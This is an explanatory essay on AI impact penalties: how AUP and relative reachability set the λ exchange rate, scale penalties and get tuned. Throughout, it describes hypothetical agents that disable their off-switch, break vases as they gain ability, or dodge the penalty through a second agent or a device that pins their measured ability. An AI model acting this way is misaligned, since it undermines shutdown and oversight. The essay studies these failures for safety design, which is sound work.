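In Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant, the agent must choose among several reactions that produce different kinds of waste, but the penalty counts only kilograms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reaction releases 2 kilograms of toxic waste, another releases 5 kilograms of oxygen, and both earn a task reward of 10. The toxic reaction scores 10 − 2λ and the harmless one scores 10 − 5λ.

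The agent chooses the toxic reaction at every positive λ up to 5, where that reaction's score reaches zero. Above 5, the agent shuts the plant down. No value of λ makes the agent choose the oxygen reaction, even though that reaction makes just as much of the product and hurts nobody.

The designer could fix this by counting each kilogram of toxic waste as 100 units and each kilogram of oxygen as zero. The agent would then choose the oxygen reaction at every positive λ. But to set these weights, the designer must know which substances harm people. Lindner and colleagues suppose that the possible reactions are unknown in advance, so the designer would need a general way to judge unforeseen waste products.

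### The bucket of water

Dangerous and safe waste products at least differ chemically. *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) gives an example in which the physical facts stay the same and only people's preferences differ. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and a bucket of water stands in front of it. The bucket water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. The fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way.

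If a robot empties a bucket of water into a pool, whether it can undo this depends on what people want from the water. If they only need a bucketful, the robot can dip the bucket back into the pool. If somebody carefully balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, restoring the mixture takes a lot of difficult work. If the water came from the last bath someone's husband took before he died, nobody can get it back.

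Turner replied in a comment on the post that a reasonably farsighted AUP agent would walk around the bucket, because kicking it would change the agent's attainable utility for most goals. He added that leaving the bucket alone carries no real risk. But Armstrong pointed out that the robot must sometimes be willing to kick it. Almost anything an agent does causes a large and irreversible loss by the standards of some possible goal, so an agent that avoided all such losses would do nothing.

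Others in the discussion tried to distinguish the cases without asking what people prefer. Michael Cohen suggested that AUP would do this through replacement cost. An expensive salt mixture could be useful for many goals, so losing it would reduce the agent's attainable utility on each by roughly what it costs to make the mixture again. Few goals depend on the exact molecules. This seems to work for the industrial water, but it gives the wrong result for the husband's bath water, which is useful for hardly any goal except his widow's. Donald Hobson proposed looking at later consequences, such as whether the wrong salts would make a nuclear reactor explode, and counting an effect as significant if it predictably involves a lot of energy. That test also leaves out the widow's loss. Armstrong answered that people's idea of what is acceptably similar does not match physical measures of this kind.

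Krakovna replied that λ and the weights serve different purposes. If the robot has to put out a fire at the far end of the pool, the designer can set λ low so that the robot will accept irreversible effects to get there. To make the robot distinguish precious water from ordinary water, the designer can put different weights on the reachable states or the auxiliary goals. Armstrong agreed. The weights are needed because a low λ also reduces the penalty for harming anything else in the robot's path, including swimmers.

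In their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues had already proposed giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people often value the reachability of some states much more than others. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and value-agnostic. In her view, preferences can enter through the way the measure represents the world, the weights, or both. She was unsure whether learning these preferences would be easier than learning human values in general, but thought that a separate impact term might at least make the agent's objective easier to interpret.

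### Penalties for good effects

Choosing the function f also requires a judgment, because f determines whether the agent is penalized for improvements, as it is in AUP. *Worrying about the Vase* quotes Krakovna's objection that a symmetric distance penalizes an agent equally for breaking a vase and for preventing one from breaking. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the agent in the chemical plant discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide. The agent ought to use this method, but an impact penalty would encourage it not to interfere.

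Turner and colleagues accept this drawback to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. AUP passed all five of their tests, but a version that did not penalize gains failed the off-switch test.

Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues show a drawback of counting gains in the penalty. With the inaction baseline, every agent whose penalty counted gains put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. A relative reachability agent whose penalty counted only losses, and ignored how long it takes to reach a state, left the vase safe. It could always put the vase back, so it had lost no options and had no penalty to reduce. The stepwise baseline kept agents from putting the vase back under either kind of penalty.

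*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* takes the opposite position and penalizes only negative effects. A designer could also compromise by penalizing each unit of gain at some fraction κ of the penalty for a unit of loss. Relative reachability sets κ to 0 and AUP sets it to 1. A higher κ gives the agent less reason to resist shutdown or collect power, but also less reason to do anything helpful that its task reward leaves out. How much help to give up for that protection is a value judgment that a designer can't make by changing λ, because λ multiplies the penalties for gains and losses alike.

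### Many small harms and one large harm

The impact measure adds up the impacts of separate side effects, so the catastrophe in the four-plan example counted the same as 21 broken vases. Likewise, if scratching a chair has an impact of 1 and injuring a person has an impact of 100, one injury counts the same as 100 scratched chairs.

A convex penalty, which grows faster than the impact itself, is one way to change this. If the designer squares each impact before adding, 100 scratched chairs still add 100 to the penalty, but an injury adds 10,000. However, the agent can now greatly reduce its penalty by dividing a large harm into small pieces. Draining a lake all at once, with an impact of 100, would add 10,000, while draining it over 100 steps, with an impact of 1 each, would add only 100.

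Squaring the total instead of each step removes this loophole, since the penalty for the lake is 10,000 either way. But then the penalty for 100 scratched chairs is also 10,000, the same as for the injury. The penalty for each scratch also depends on what the agent has already done, so the first scratch adds 1 and the hundredth adds 100² − 99², or 199. This makes sense if small harms get worse as they accumulate, as with pollution in a river, but it makes less sense for chairs in different houses.

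Relative reachability has the opposite tendency. In the room with two vases, breaking the second added only half as much to the penalty as breaking the first. In a room with 100 vases, each one the agent breaks also adds half as much as the one before, so the tenth adds about 0.001. The penalty for breaking all 100 is slightly less than twice the penalty for breaking one, and an agent that has already broken nine has almost no reason to avoid breaking the tenth.

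The designer could also avoid adding the differences together. One of the penalties that Armstrong and Levinstein suggest uses only the largest difference between the world with the AI and the world without it, and Naiff and Goel apply the same idea to a list of features. This prevents small improvements in many features from outweighing a disaster in one. *low impact versus low side effects* gives an example of such a trade, in which an AI tries to bring the world close to one with no cancer and no terrible side effects. The AI finds that the easiest way is to take control of everybody's brain, which counts against it on only a few variables. But if only the largest difference matters, the agent can cause any number of smaller ones without increasing the penalty.

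Armstrong and Levinstein note that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact even if none does individually. A convex penalty on each agent does not prevent this, because it penalizes small impacts least per unit of impact.

### The case for random goals

Turner and colleagues reply that the designer may not need to choose the right goals, because the ability to achieve one goal tends to go along with the ability to achieve others. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) hopes that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals also stays able to pursue the correct one. If so, its side effects will not be very bad by the standards of the correct goal, even though nobody has written that goal down.

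Turner and colleagues succeeded with only five random goals, which supports the idea that the abilities to achieve different goals are related. If they were unrelated, they argue, they would have needed to generate an enormous number of goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". Later, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used just one random goal in much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die out.

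This is good evidence that random goals can be used to detect damage, but weaker evidence that they weigh different kinds of damage correctly. In each of their original small test worlds, Turner and colleagues checked for one side effect and deducted 2 points if it occurred. An agent could pass by penalizing that side effect heavily enough, without ever having to decide which of two side effects was worse.

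The room with the lamp and the vase shows how the proportions can go wrong. Suppose each of the room's 20 states has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the robot is so patient that its attainable utility is the reward of the best state it can reach. The highest of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so with all 20 states available the robot can expect 20/21, or about 0.952. If it breaks the vase, it has 10 states left and can expect 10/11, a loss of 0.043. If it breaks the lamp, it has 2 states left and can expect 2/3, a loss of 0.286.

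Random goals register both losses, as Turner and colleagues would predict. But before any scaling, the average penalty for the lamp is 6.6 times the penalty for the vase, compared with 1.8 times under relative reachability. If the designer describes the lamp only as working or broken, the two penalties are equal again. Generating more random goals brings the penalties closer to these averages but doesn't change the ratio between the averages.

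In the discussion of the bucket, Turner answered a related concern by pointing out that AUP uses states in these test worlds only because the agent observes them directly. In a partially observable world, the auxiliary goals would concern what the agent's sensors record. He concluded that designers don't have to think about molecules. Krakovna objected that a value-agnostic measure still can't distinguish precious water from ordinary water. A camera wouldn't help, since the husband's bath water looks the same as any other water.

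For partially observable worlds, Turner and colleagues speculate that a few auxiliary goals with some relevance to the task would work well. They suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using what it has learned about those goals as the auxiliary set for a more ambitious task. The penalty would then cover disturbing vases, making messes and interfering with the equipment, without the designer having to list each side effect. It would also give these side effects more weight than anything the designer had not thought to train the agent on.

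## Scaling the penalty by what the agent is able to achieve

AUP's penalty adds up changes in auxiliary returns, which have arbitrary units. If a designer multiplied all the auxiliary rewards by 1,000, the penalty would be 1,000 times larger and, with the same λ, the agent would be far more cautious. Turner and colleagues therefore divide the penalty by a quantity measured in the same units. The choice of divisor determines what a given value of λ means and affects how much damage the agent accepts as it becomes more capable.

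### Dividing by total ability

The divisor in their experiments is

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

This is the sum of the best returns the agent could still get on its auxiliary goals if it did nothing for one step. The auxiliary rewards have to be positive, so that the sum is too. The agent's reward for taking action a in state s is then

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The factory robot's best returns after doing nothing were 10, 8 and 5, so SCALE is their sum, 23. Shoving the paint bucket had a penalty of 7, so the scaled penalty is 7/23, or about 0.304. With λ = 0.67, shoving the bucket subtracts 0.204 from the robot's task reward. If the designer doubles every auxiliary reward, the scaled penalty becomes 14/46, which is the same value.

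Unlike multiplication, adding a constant b to every auxiliary reward at every step changes the scaled penalty. A robot pursuing one of those goals forever would behave the same way, since it gets the extra b whatever it does. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by c and adding b multiplies the unscaled penalty by c. The constant raises every return by b/(1 − γ), which cancels because the penalty consists of differences between returns. It doesn't cancel in SCALE, which is a sum of returns. With γ = 0.996, adding 0.1 to each auxiliary reward raises each return by 25 and SCALE from 23 to 98. The scaled penalty for shoving the bucket falls from 0.304 to 0.071, so the robot will now do it for less than a quarter of the task reward it needed before.

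Full invariance requires a divisor that is also a penalty. As an alternative, the paper offers dividing by the penalty of some mild action. If rolling forward one square changes the robot's auxiliary returns by 0.5 in total, shoving the bucket counts as 14 such moves, and it still counts as 14 if the returns are all rescaled or shifted by a constant. The designer has to pick the mild action, though, and its penalty may be close to zero in some states, which would make the scaled penalties for the robot's other actions there enormous.

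### What a coefficient of 1 means

In most of the small test worlds that Turner and colleagues used, the agent gets a task reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and the episode then ends. Once it has ended, the agent can't earn anything on any auxiliary goal, so all its auxiliary returns are zero. The penalty for the final step is therefore

Σ |0 − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅) = SCALE(s)

and the scaled penalty is exactly 1. The agent receives 1 − λ for finishing. With their default λ of 0.67, that is 0.33. When λ is above 1 it is negative, and since the agent can get zero by doing nothing, it never finishes. This is true in every one of these worlds, even though the auxiliary goals are random.

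λ is the amount of task reward that the agent treats as equal to its entire measured ability to achieve auxiliary goals. At λ = 1, losing all of that ability cancels the reward for completing the task. At λ = 0.67, losing a tenth of it incurs a penalty of 0.067. This scaled coefficient is easier to interpret than an unscaled one, and the designer doesn't need to search above 1, because no higher value is useful in these worlds.

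However, the threshold of 1 depends on two conventions. The first is that the goal is worth 1; if it were worth 5, the agent would finish at any λ below 5. The second is that finishing ends the episode. A real factory robot can still clean the floor after completing a delivery, so it would lose little or nothing by finishing if the episode continued.

The second convention also affects side effects along the way. Every route to the goal has the same final penalty, λ, so it doesn't influence which route the agent prefers. But it does influence whether the agent goes at all. Suppose the only available route destroys a fraction x of the agent's ability before it arrives. Ignoring discounting and other small penalties, the agent takes the route if

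1 − λ − λx > 0, that is, if x < (1 − λ)/λ

With λ = 0.67, the agent will give up as much as 49 percent of its ability to reach the goal, and with λ = 0.9, as much as 11 percent. If finishing had no penalty, the condition would be x < 1/λ, and the agent would accept losing all of that ability at either value of λ. Much of the agent's restraint in these tests therefore comes from a rule about when episodes end.

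The off-switch test shows the same thing. The agent cannot reach the goal without disabling its off-switch, and the version of AUP that compares one action with one no-op leaves the switch alone only when λ is above 1. Above that value, finishing the job is no longer worthwhile, which removes the agent's only reason to stay on. The penalty for disabling the switch contributes little to this result. In the earlier example, where the auxiliary reward was 1 for every step the agent stayed on, disabling the switch immediately changed a return of 249 by 1, so the scaled penalty is about 0.004.

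### A more capable agent breaks the vase

The agent gives up λ/SCALE(s) of task reward to avoid losing one unit of auxiliary return. SCALE(s) is the agent's ability, so this rate falls as the agent becomes more able.

Suppose breaking a vase reduces a robot's auxiliary return by 1 unit, λ is 0.67, and a shortcut through the vase gains 0.05 of task reward. If the robot's total ability is 10, the penalty is 0.67 × 1/10 = 0.067. This is more than the 0.05 gain, so the robot walks around the vase. If its total ability is 100 and nothing else changes, the penalty is 0.0067, and the robot breaks the vase. The penalty equals the gain when total ability is 13.4, so the robot's choice changes there.

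The effect disappears if the loss grows in proportion to the robot's total ability. If the robot becomes ten times better at everything, including using the vase, then breaking the vase removes 10 units out of 100 and the penalty is 0.067 again. The same is true if the extra ability comes from a longer list of auxiliary goals, as long as vases matter to the same share of them. But the effect remains if the robot gains skills unrelated to vases, such as writing software or trading shares, because its total becomes much larger and the vase is a smaller part of it.

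The loss might even shrink, because a more capable robot can probably make or buy another vase more easily. Its penalty then falls both because the loss is smaller and because that loss is divided by a larger number, while the owner loses as much as before. AUP uses the agent's ability to achieve goals as a proxy for people's ability to achieve theirs, and the proxy gets worse as the gap between those abilities grows.

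A scaling that removes arbitrary units will probably also ignore a uniform growth in the agent's ability. If all the auxiliary returns are ten times larger than last month, the designer may have multiplied the rewards by ten, or the robot may have become ten times as able. The returns are the same numbers in both cases, so a formula that uses only those numbers must give the same result in both.

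One solution is to give up invariance to the scale of the auxiliary rewards. A later version of AUP, for larger environments, divides the penalty by the number of auxiliary goals without rescaling the returns. With 30 auxiliary goals, the vase contributes 1/30 to the penalty whether the robot's total ability is 10 or 100. But doubling the auxiliary rewards doubles the penalty, so the designer has to halve λ to compensate.

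Dividing by current ability also makes the total penalty depend on how quickly ability changes. If the robot quadruples its ability from 10 to 40 in one step, the scaled penalty is 30/10 = 3, so at λ = 0.67 the robot loses 2.01 of task reward. If it doubles its ability twice, the scaled penalty is 10/10 and then 20/20, and it loses 1.34 in total. If it takes twenty steps of about 7.2 percent each, it loses about 0.96. These figures ignore discounting and assume that the robot's ability would otherwise have stayed level. An agent that would earn an extra 1.5 by quadrupling its ability would therefore do it in twenty steps but not in one.

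Losses work the other way. Falling from 40 to 10 at once has a scaled penalty of 30/40, or 0.75, while two successive halvings add up to 1. So this scaling penalizes gradual gains in power less than sudden ones, and gradual losses more. It would be odd for a designer to want the smaller penalty on gradual gains, since AUP penalizes gains to discourage agents from collecting power.

The agent may incur no penalty for becoming more able. If engineers install a better planning module or connect the robot to new tools, its total ability rises without any action on its part, and the same λ then permits more damage.

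### Measuring impact in paperclips

Dividing by the penalty of a mild action goes back to AUP's first version. *Towards a New Impact Measure* proposes connecting the agent to a device that, when it receives a signal, uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. At every time step, the agent estimates how much sending that signal would change its attainable utilities. It then divides its penalties by this estimate, called the *impact unit*.

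The agent's utility for a plan is what the plan achieves, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus the total penalty divided by N impact units. The designer chooses N, which sets the exchange rate, with 1/N serving as λ. N also acts as a budget, because a plan with a total penalty of more than N impact units scores below zero, and the agent prefers to do nothing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking the vase changes the agent's attainable utilities as much as making 200 paperclips would, and that the shortcut adds 0.05 to its utility. If N = 10,000, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.02, so the agent breaks it. Lowering N to 2,000 raises the penalty to 0.1, and the agent goes around. People with no feeling for what λ = 0.67 means can at least form an opinion about whether an agent should be allowed an impact equivalent to making 2,000 paperclips.

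An agent could cheat by making paperclips harder to make. If it used up most of the available energy, one more paperclip would take a larger share of what was left, so the unit would grow and every other impact would measure smaller. To prevent this, the post applies a penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expects to increase the unit. Utility cannot exceed 1, so no such action is worthwhile. The agent can also calculate the unit for 50 similar small actions, take the smallest result above zero, and keep the smallest value it has ever calculated. The unit is meant to be at most the impact of making one paperclip. If it is exactly zero, the agent applies the 1.01 penalty to everything except doing nothing, and its operators can take it offline.

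Keeping the smallest value means the unit can only fall, so the penalty for a given change in attainable utility can only rise over time. This is the opposite of what happened with SCALE. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes an agent with a solar system's worth of matter turned into computing hardware. The post predicts that penalties and the impact budget would stay roughly the same because the agent keeps recalculating the unit, although the agent might make several times as many paperclips by using that budget more efficiently.

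Penalties stay the same only if the paperclip's effect and the other side effects shrink by the same proportion. One paperclip uses a much smaller share of a solar system's resources than of a workshop's. If its effect on the agent's attainable utilities falls to a tenth, and the effect of breaking the vase doesn't change, breaking the vase becomes equivalent to making 2,000 paperclips instead of 200. At N = 10,000, the penalty for breaking it is now 0.2, and an agent that used to take the shortcut goes around. Too large a penalty is safer than too small a one, but it could also leave a powerful agent unable to do anything useful.

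A critic of the post raised a related difficulty. People may be used to the paperclip device, while any other action makes them slightly more likely to switch the agent off. Suppose making one paperclip reduces the agent's attainable utility by a millionth, and moving a chair raises the chance of a shutdown by one in a thousand. Shutdown takes away all the agent's attainable utility, so moving the chair counts as 1,000 paperclips, and the agent might be unable to move chairs.

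The post treats this sensitivity as an advantage. It calculates the unit from the paperclip's immediate effects, which exclude small changes in the probability of shutdown, and speculates that agents will therefore be much less likely to do things people might disapprove of. The two views are compatible, since the agent would avoid both actions that make people nervous and a great many harmless ones.

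The paperclip defines one unit of impact but not how many units are acceptable. Turner suggested starting with a small N and raising it, because he had found no way to set the right level automatically and robustly without judging what matters to people.

### Scaling by the disadvantage of inaction

By 2020, Turner was concerned that dividing by attainable utility shrinks the penalty as the agent becomes more powerful, as the vase example illustrates. Turner thought that important changes in a very capable agent's power might barely change its attainable utility, because such an agent can achieve nearly everything its goal allows, even from inside a sealed computer. Going from 50 to 90 percent of the best possible outcome may only require being more useful to its designers. Going from 90 to 99 percent is a smaller gain, but it may involve taking power away from people, which is much worse.

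Turner's second concern was that an agent could get around the penalty by manipulating its measured ability to achieve the auxiliary goals. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. The agent could build a machine that interferes whenever the agent starts pursuing survival for its own sake. The agent's measured ability to survive would stay the same while it gained as much power as it liked for its real goal.

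Turner's answer was to drop the separate auxiliary goals and use the agent's own task reward as the auxiliary reward. The reasoning was that an agent gains power in order to do better at its own goal, and it can't become better able to achieve that goal without the penalty registering it. The revised penalty leaves out any reward the agent receives immediately, ignores decreases, and has a new divisor:

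λ · max(F(a) − F(∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

F(a) is the best return the agent can expect from the next step onward if it takes action a now. V(s) is the best return it can get from its present state, so V(s) − Q(s, ∅) is what it loses by doing nothing for one step. If this loss is zero, doing nothing is the best option, and the agent does that.

Suppose a very capable agent can get a return of 0.95 by acting now and 0.94 by waiting one step. Its best action brings no immediate reward but improves its future return by 0.01, ignoring discounting. Before multiplying by λ, dividing by the return after inaction gives a penalty of 0.01/0.94, or about 0.011. The new penalty divides by the disadvantage of inaction instead, which gives 0.01/0.01 = 1. This is 94 times larger, and it would still be 1 if the two returns were 0.9995 and 0.9994.

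Turner tried this version on the off-switch test. Under the original scaling, the agent that compared one action with one no-op disabled the switch and completed the level whenever λ was 1 or less. Under the new scaling, it did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. An engineer who kept λ at 0.5 while moving from the original scaling to the new one would therefore see the agent stop disabling its switch.

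The two thresholds come from different penalties. Under the original scaling, nearly all the penalty came from finishing the level. Under the new one, finishing has no penalty, because its reward is immediate and immediate reward doesn't count. The penalty comes from the earlier steps. On each step along the best route to the goal that earns nothing yet, the numerator and the denominator are almost the same, so the penalty is about λ. If a route has k such steps and a reward of 1 at the end, the agent should set out only when λ is below about 1/k. Eight steps would give a threshold of 0.125, while 80 steps would need a λ of about 0.0125 or less, even if the longer route did no more damage.

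The table shows how much the meaning of λ varies with the divisor.

| The penalty is divided by | λ is the task reward given up to avoid |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A change of one unit in the return on one auxiliary goal |
| The number of auxiliary goals | A change of one unit in the return on every auxiliary goal |
| SCALE | The loss of all measured ability |
| The penalty of a mild action | The impact of one mild action |
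| The impact unit (with λ = 1/N) | The impact of one paperclip |
| The disadvantage of inaction | About one step along the best route to the agent's own goal |

### Doing nothing or maximizing reward

Victoria Krakovna objected that this version sets the task reward and the penalty directly against each other. Following an argument by Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, Krakovna expected the agent to either do nothing or just maximize its reward, depending on λ.

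For example, suppose an agent would lose 0.1 of its return by doing nothing for a step. It has three actions that earn no immediate reward but raise its future return by 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 compared with doing nothing. For simplicity, this example ignores discounting and later penalties. With λ = 0.2, the penalties are 0.04, 0.1 and 0.2, each twice the benefit, so the agent does nothing. With λ = 0.05, the penalties are 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, each half the benefit, so the agent does best with the most ambitious action. The agent's choice switches at λ = 0.1. No value of λ makes it prefer either of the milder actions, because the benefit and the penalty are both proportional to the same improvement.

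An off-switch test can't reveal this problem, because the agent's only sensible options are to disable the switch and finish the task, or to do neither. Krakovna proposed a test with three options, in which the agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, put a strawberry on a plate while taking over the world, or do nothing. To pass, Turner's version would have to choose the first option at some value of λ, instead of jumping between the other two as λ changes.

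Krakovna also doubted that penalizing gains in the agent's own ability would prevent side effects. Suppose an AI is rewarded for designing new viruses in a laboratory. If it lets one escape and causes a pandemic, it doesn't get better at designing viruses, so this penalty doesn't apply. The penalty does apply if it reads a biology textbook, because that makes it better at the task. A penalty based on random auxiliary goals would presumably apply to the pandemic, since the pandemic would interfere with many of those goals.

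Shah thought that replacing the auxiliary goals gave up the most valuable part of AUP. An agent's ability to achieve a range of goals it isn't pursuing is a good, though not foolproof, proxy for its power. Without the auxiliary goals, Shah argued, the instruction becomes roughly "optimize for this reward, but don't optimize for it in the long term". Shah preferred simpler methods with a similar effect, such as having an agent stop once its result is good enough.

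Turner defended the underlying idea with the example of a factory manager. An owner can tell the manager, "make me a lot of paperclips this month, but I'll fire you if you increase production capacity or upgrade the machines", and the manager can still plan ahead and fix problems. Shah replied that this instruction is clear only because the owner named the forbidden things. He asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to a supplier whose steel causes fewer defects. Each of these increases what the factory can produce, but the owner would probably forbid some and welcome others.

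Turner largely agreed with the critics that the equations didn't work as well as hoped and were unsuitable for worlds such as those based on the Game of Life, where the concern is damage to particular patterns. Turner had been trying to address a different danger, a superintelligent agent that seeks power, but thought penalties based on random goals fail there too, because the agent could build a device that held its auxiliary returns constant. Krakovna was not convinced that power-seeking would be the main source of harm from such agents, and the escaped virus example was meant to show why.

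Stuart Armstrong's objection applies to any penalty of this kind, whatever its divisor. Attainable utility depends on what the agent could do in future. If the agent can restrict its own future actions, for instance by building a second agent that holds it back, it can make its attainable utility the same whether it acts or does nothing. The penalty then disappears, while the second agent pursues the goal without restraint. Turner basically agreed that this was the fundamental issue, but pointed out that earlier objections to AUP had often been fixed by changing the design, and hoped that this one could be too. The objection is serious for the exchange rate because no coefficient has any effect on an agent that can reduce the measured penalty to zero.

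### Older arguments about scaling utilities

Economists and philosophers faced the same problem of units when they tried to compare how much different people care about things. Multiplying a person's utility function by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the preferences it represents, so anyone adding two people's utilities has to choose a scale for each.

The zero-to-one rule gives each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best outcome a utility of 1. Dividing by SCALE is similar, since it treats the agent's total ability as 1 and measures losses as fractions of it. The usual objection is that the rule ignores differences in how much people have at stake. Suppose a group must choose between two outcomes, and one person slightly prefers the first while another would lose a leg in it. If these are the only outcomes under consideration, the rule gives both people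 a stake of exactly 1. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the rule is nevertheless the right way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied, and concluded that such comparisons are a poor way to compare how well off people are.

William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord addressed the problem in 2020 for someone unsure which of several moral theories is right. They proposed scaling the theories so that each has the same variance across the available options, and argued that this is the best way to give the theories equal influence. Suppose there are 100 options. One theory values a single option at 1 and the rest at 0, while another values 50 at 1 and 50 at 0. The zero-to-one rule gives both theories the same difference between a good and a bad option. Their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 0.5, so equalizing the variance makes that difference about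 five times as large for the first theory as for the second.

But if the list shrinks to two options, and each theory favors one of them, both standard deviations are 0.5 and the theories count equally. The scale therefore depends on which options are listed, just as SCALE depends on which auxiliary goals the designer supplies.

The closest parallel to AUP is a proposal for combining one person's conflicting preferences. It scales each preference by the gap between the outcome if the person did everything they could to satisfy it and the outcome if they did everything they could to frustrate it. Critics complain that this makes a person's values depend on their abilities. If two people care about the same things but one is more capable, their gaps differ, so an AI that learned from them would weight their preferences differently.

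Someone who wants as much happiness as possible in the universe might realistically influence one eight-billionth of it, which is one person's share among everyone alive. If they could control all of it, the gap for that preference would be eight billion times larger. For a preference that a comfortable life mostly satisfies, controlling the universe might make the gap only 2 or 100 times larger. The relative weights of the two preferences would then shift by a factor of at least 80 million, even though the person would still want the same things.

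Defenders answer that the gap is supposed to measure how much depends on the person's choices, so it should be large for someone about to program a powerful AI. They also accept that a person who did the calculation today and again in two days could get very different weights, and they recommend doing it once. AUP recalculates SCALE at every step, so its exchange rate changes whenever the agent's situation does.

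### The price of a year of life

The United Nations' Human Development Index shows how normalization can set an exchange rate that nobody chose. The index combines life expectancy, education and income per person into one number for each country. In 2010 its designers stopped averaging the three components and began taking the cube root of their product. Before multiplying the components, they put each one on a common scale. For life expectancy L, they subtracted 20 years and divided by a fixed range. For income Y, they subtracted the logarithm of a minimum income, 163 dollars a year, from the logarithm of Y and divided by a fixed range.

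Since the index multiplies its components, it stays the same when one of them rises by a small percentage and another falls by the same percentage. One more year of life raises the life component by a fraction 1/(L − 20). One more dollar raises the income component by a fraction 1/(Y × ln(Y/163)). The number of dollars that has the same effect on the index as a year of life is therefore

Y × ln(Y/163) / (L − 20)

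The index values a year of life at about 1.36 dollars in a country with an income of 200 dollars per person and a life expectancy of 50, and at about 4,770 dollars in a country with an income of 50,000 dollars and a life expectancy of 80. The second country is 250 times richer, but the index values a year of life there about 3,500 times as much. The economist Martin Ravallion calculated this value for actual countries and found that it ranged from 0.51 dollars in Zimbabwe to almost 9,000 dollars in the richest countries. On this index, a poor country with a collapsing health system could make up for the lost years of life with a very small rise in income.

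It is very unlikely that anyone on the index's staff believed a year of life in Zimbabwe was worth 51 cents. The figure arose because they set the minimum income close to Zimbabwe's own and multiplied the index's components. The fixed ranges cancel out of the formula, so changing the maximum income would not have helped. Ravallion recommended, among other things, making these trade-offs explicit.

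An agent with an impact penalty acts on its exchange rate, whereas the index only describes countries, and no government has to trade years of life for dollars at its rate. The agent's designers could calculate λ/SCALE(s) in a range of states and multiply it by the ability lost through particular kinds of damage to see how much task reward the agent would accept in return for each. They would need to repeat the calculation whenever the agent gained new tools or skills, and someone would still have to decide whether the trade-offs were acceptable.

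## Starting with a strict penalty and relaxing it

Designers usually set λ by starting with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it in steps until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the most obvious option, and Lindner and colleagues give it as an example of how designers often tune λ in practice. Designers don't need to know the right value in advance, and starting too high is harmless wherever inaction is safe, because the agent does nothing.

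With the four plans from the earlier example, the robot does nothing at λ = 10. The designer tries 9, then 8, then 7, and at 7 the robot takes the careful route. If the designer stops there, λ is still well above 1, where the robot would start breaking the vase, and 0.5, where it would switch to the catastrophe.

### Stepping over the safe range

Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that the search would go so smoothly. A designer who has little idea of the right coefficient also has little idea how fast to approach it. They point out that the range of values at which the AI does something without being dangerous may be very narrow. They imagine someone lowering the coefficient a million times while the AI does nothing, then crossing that whole range in the next step.

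The choice of units alone can cause such a jump. Suppose the robot's designer records task reward in hundreds, so that the four plans earn 0, 0.08, 0.1 and 0.3. The break-even coefficients shrink to 0.08, 0.01 and 0.005. If the designer starts at λ = 1 and subtracts 0.1 each time, the robot does nothing at the first ten settings, then chooses the catastrophe when λ reaches zero. Lindner and colleagues warn that with a fixed step size, tuning might always jump from inaction to unsafe behavior. They add that other common tuning methods have the same problem.

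Dividing λ by a fixed factor works better here than subtracting a fixed amount. The robot does its job without a catastrophe when λ is between 0.005 and 0.08, a sixteenfold range. Halving λ repeatedly from 1 gives four values in that range, and the designer could stop at the first. But another robot's range might cover only a factor of 1.5, and halving could skip it. The designer can't tell how wide the range is without reaching its lower end or knowing something about the available plans beforehand.

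### When every setting is useless or dangerous

Smaller steps don't help if no safe range exists. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this the central failure of the method. They argue that low impact may be impossible when it is clear that an AI has done something. People might report what it did, spread the news and comment on it, which might affect AI development, economic policy and even philosophy. If the AI can predict these effects, every useful action has a large impact.

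Suppose news of the robot's activity adds 50 units of impact to each of the four plans except doing nothing. The careful route now has an impact of 51, the shortcut 53 and the catastrophe 93. Their break-even coefficients against doing nothing are 8/51, 10/53 and 30/93, or about 0.16, 0.19 and 0.32. So as λ falls, the catastrophe is the first plan to beat doing nothing, and the robot doesn't take the careful route at any λ. With these rewards, any fixed addition above 17 units has the same result.

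Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem in chaotic environments, where small disturbances grow into large differences. If walking across a room changes the weather weeks later, the penalty for walking is large. The agent then stands still unless λ is low, but with a low λ the penalty may no longer prevent real damage. They note that it matters which actions have this effect. An enormous penalty for firing a weapon barely limits the agent, because it can do most jobs without firing one, but it can't do much without moving.

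Better prediction makes this worse. An agent with a crude model of the weather won't foresee that its footsteps affect it, while one with a powerful physics engine might. Designers can't solve the problem by keeping the agent ignorant, since it needs to predict harmful consequences to avoid them. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, averaged over all disturbances from other sources. A footstep would then count for little, because many other things disturb the weather too. As of 2021, they knew of no impact penalty that did this.

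The chemical plant has no safe setting for a different reason. Its penalty favors the toxic reaction at every λ low enough for the plant to run. A designer who lowered λ, even in tiny steps, would see the plant stay idle and then start up with the toxic reaction.

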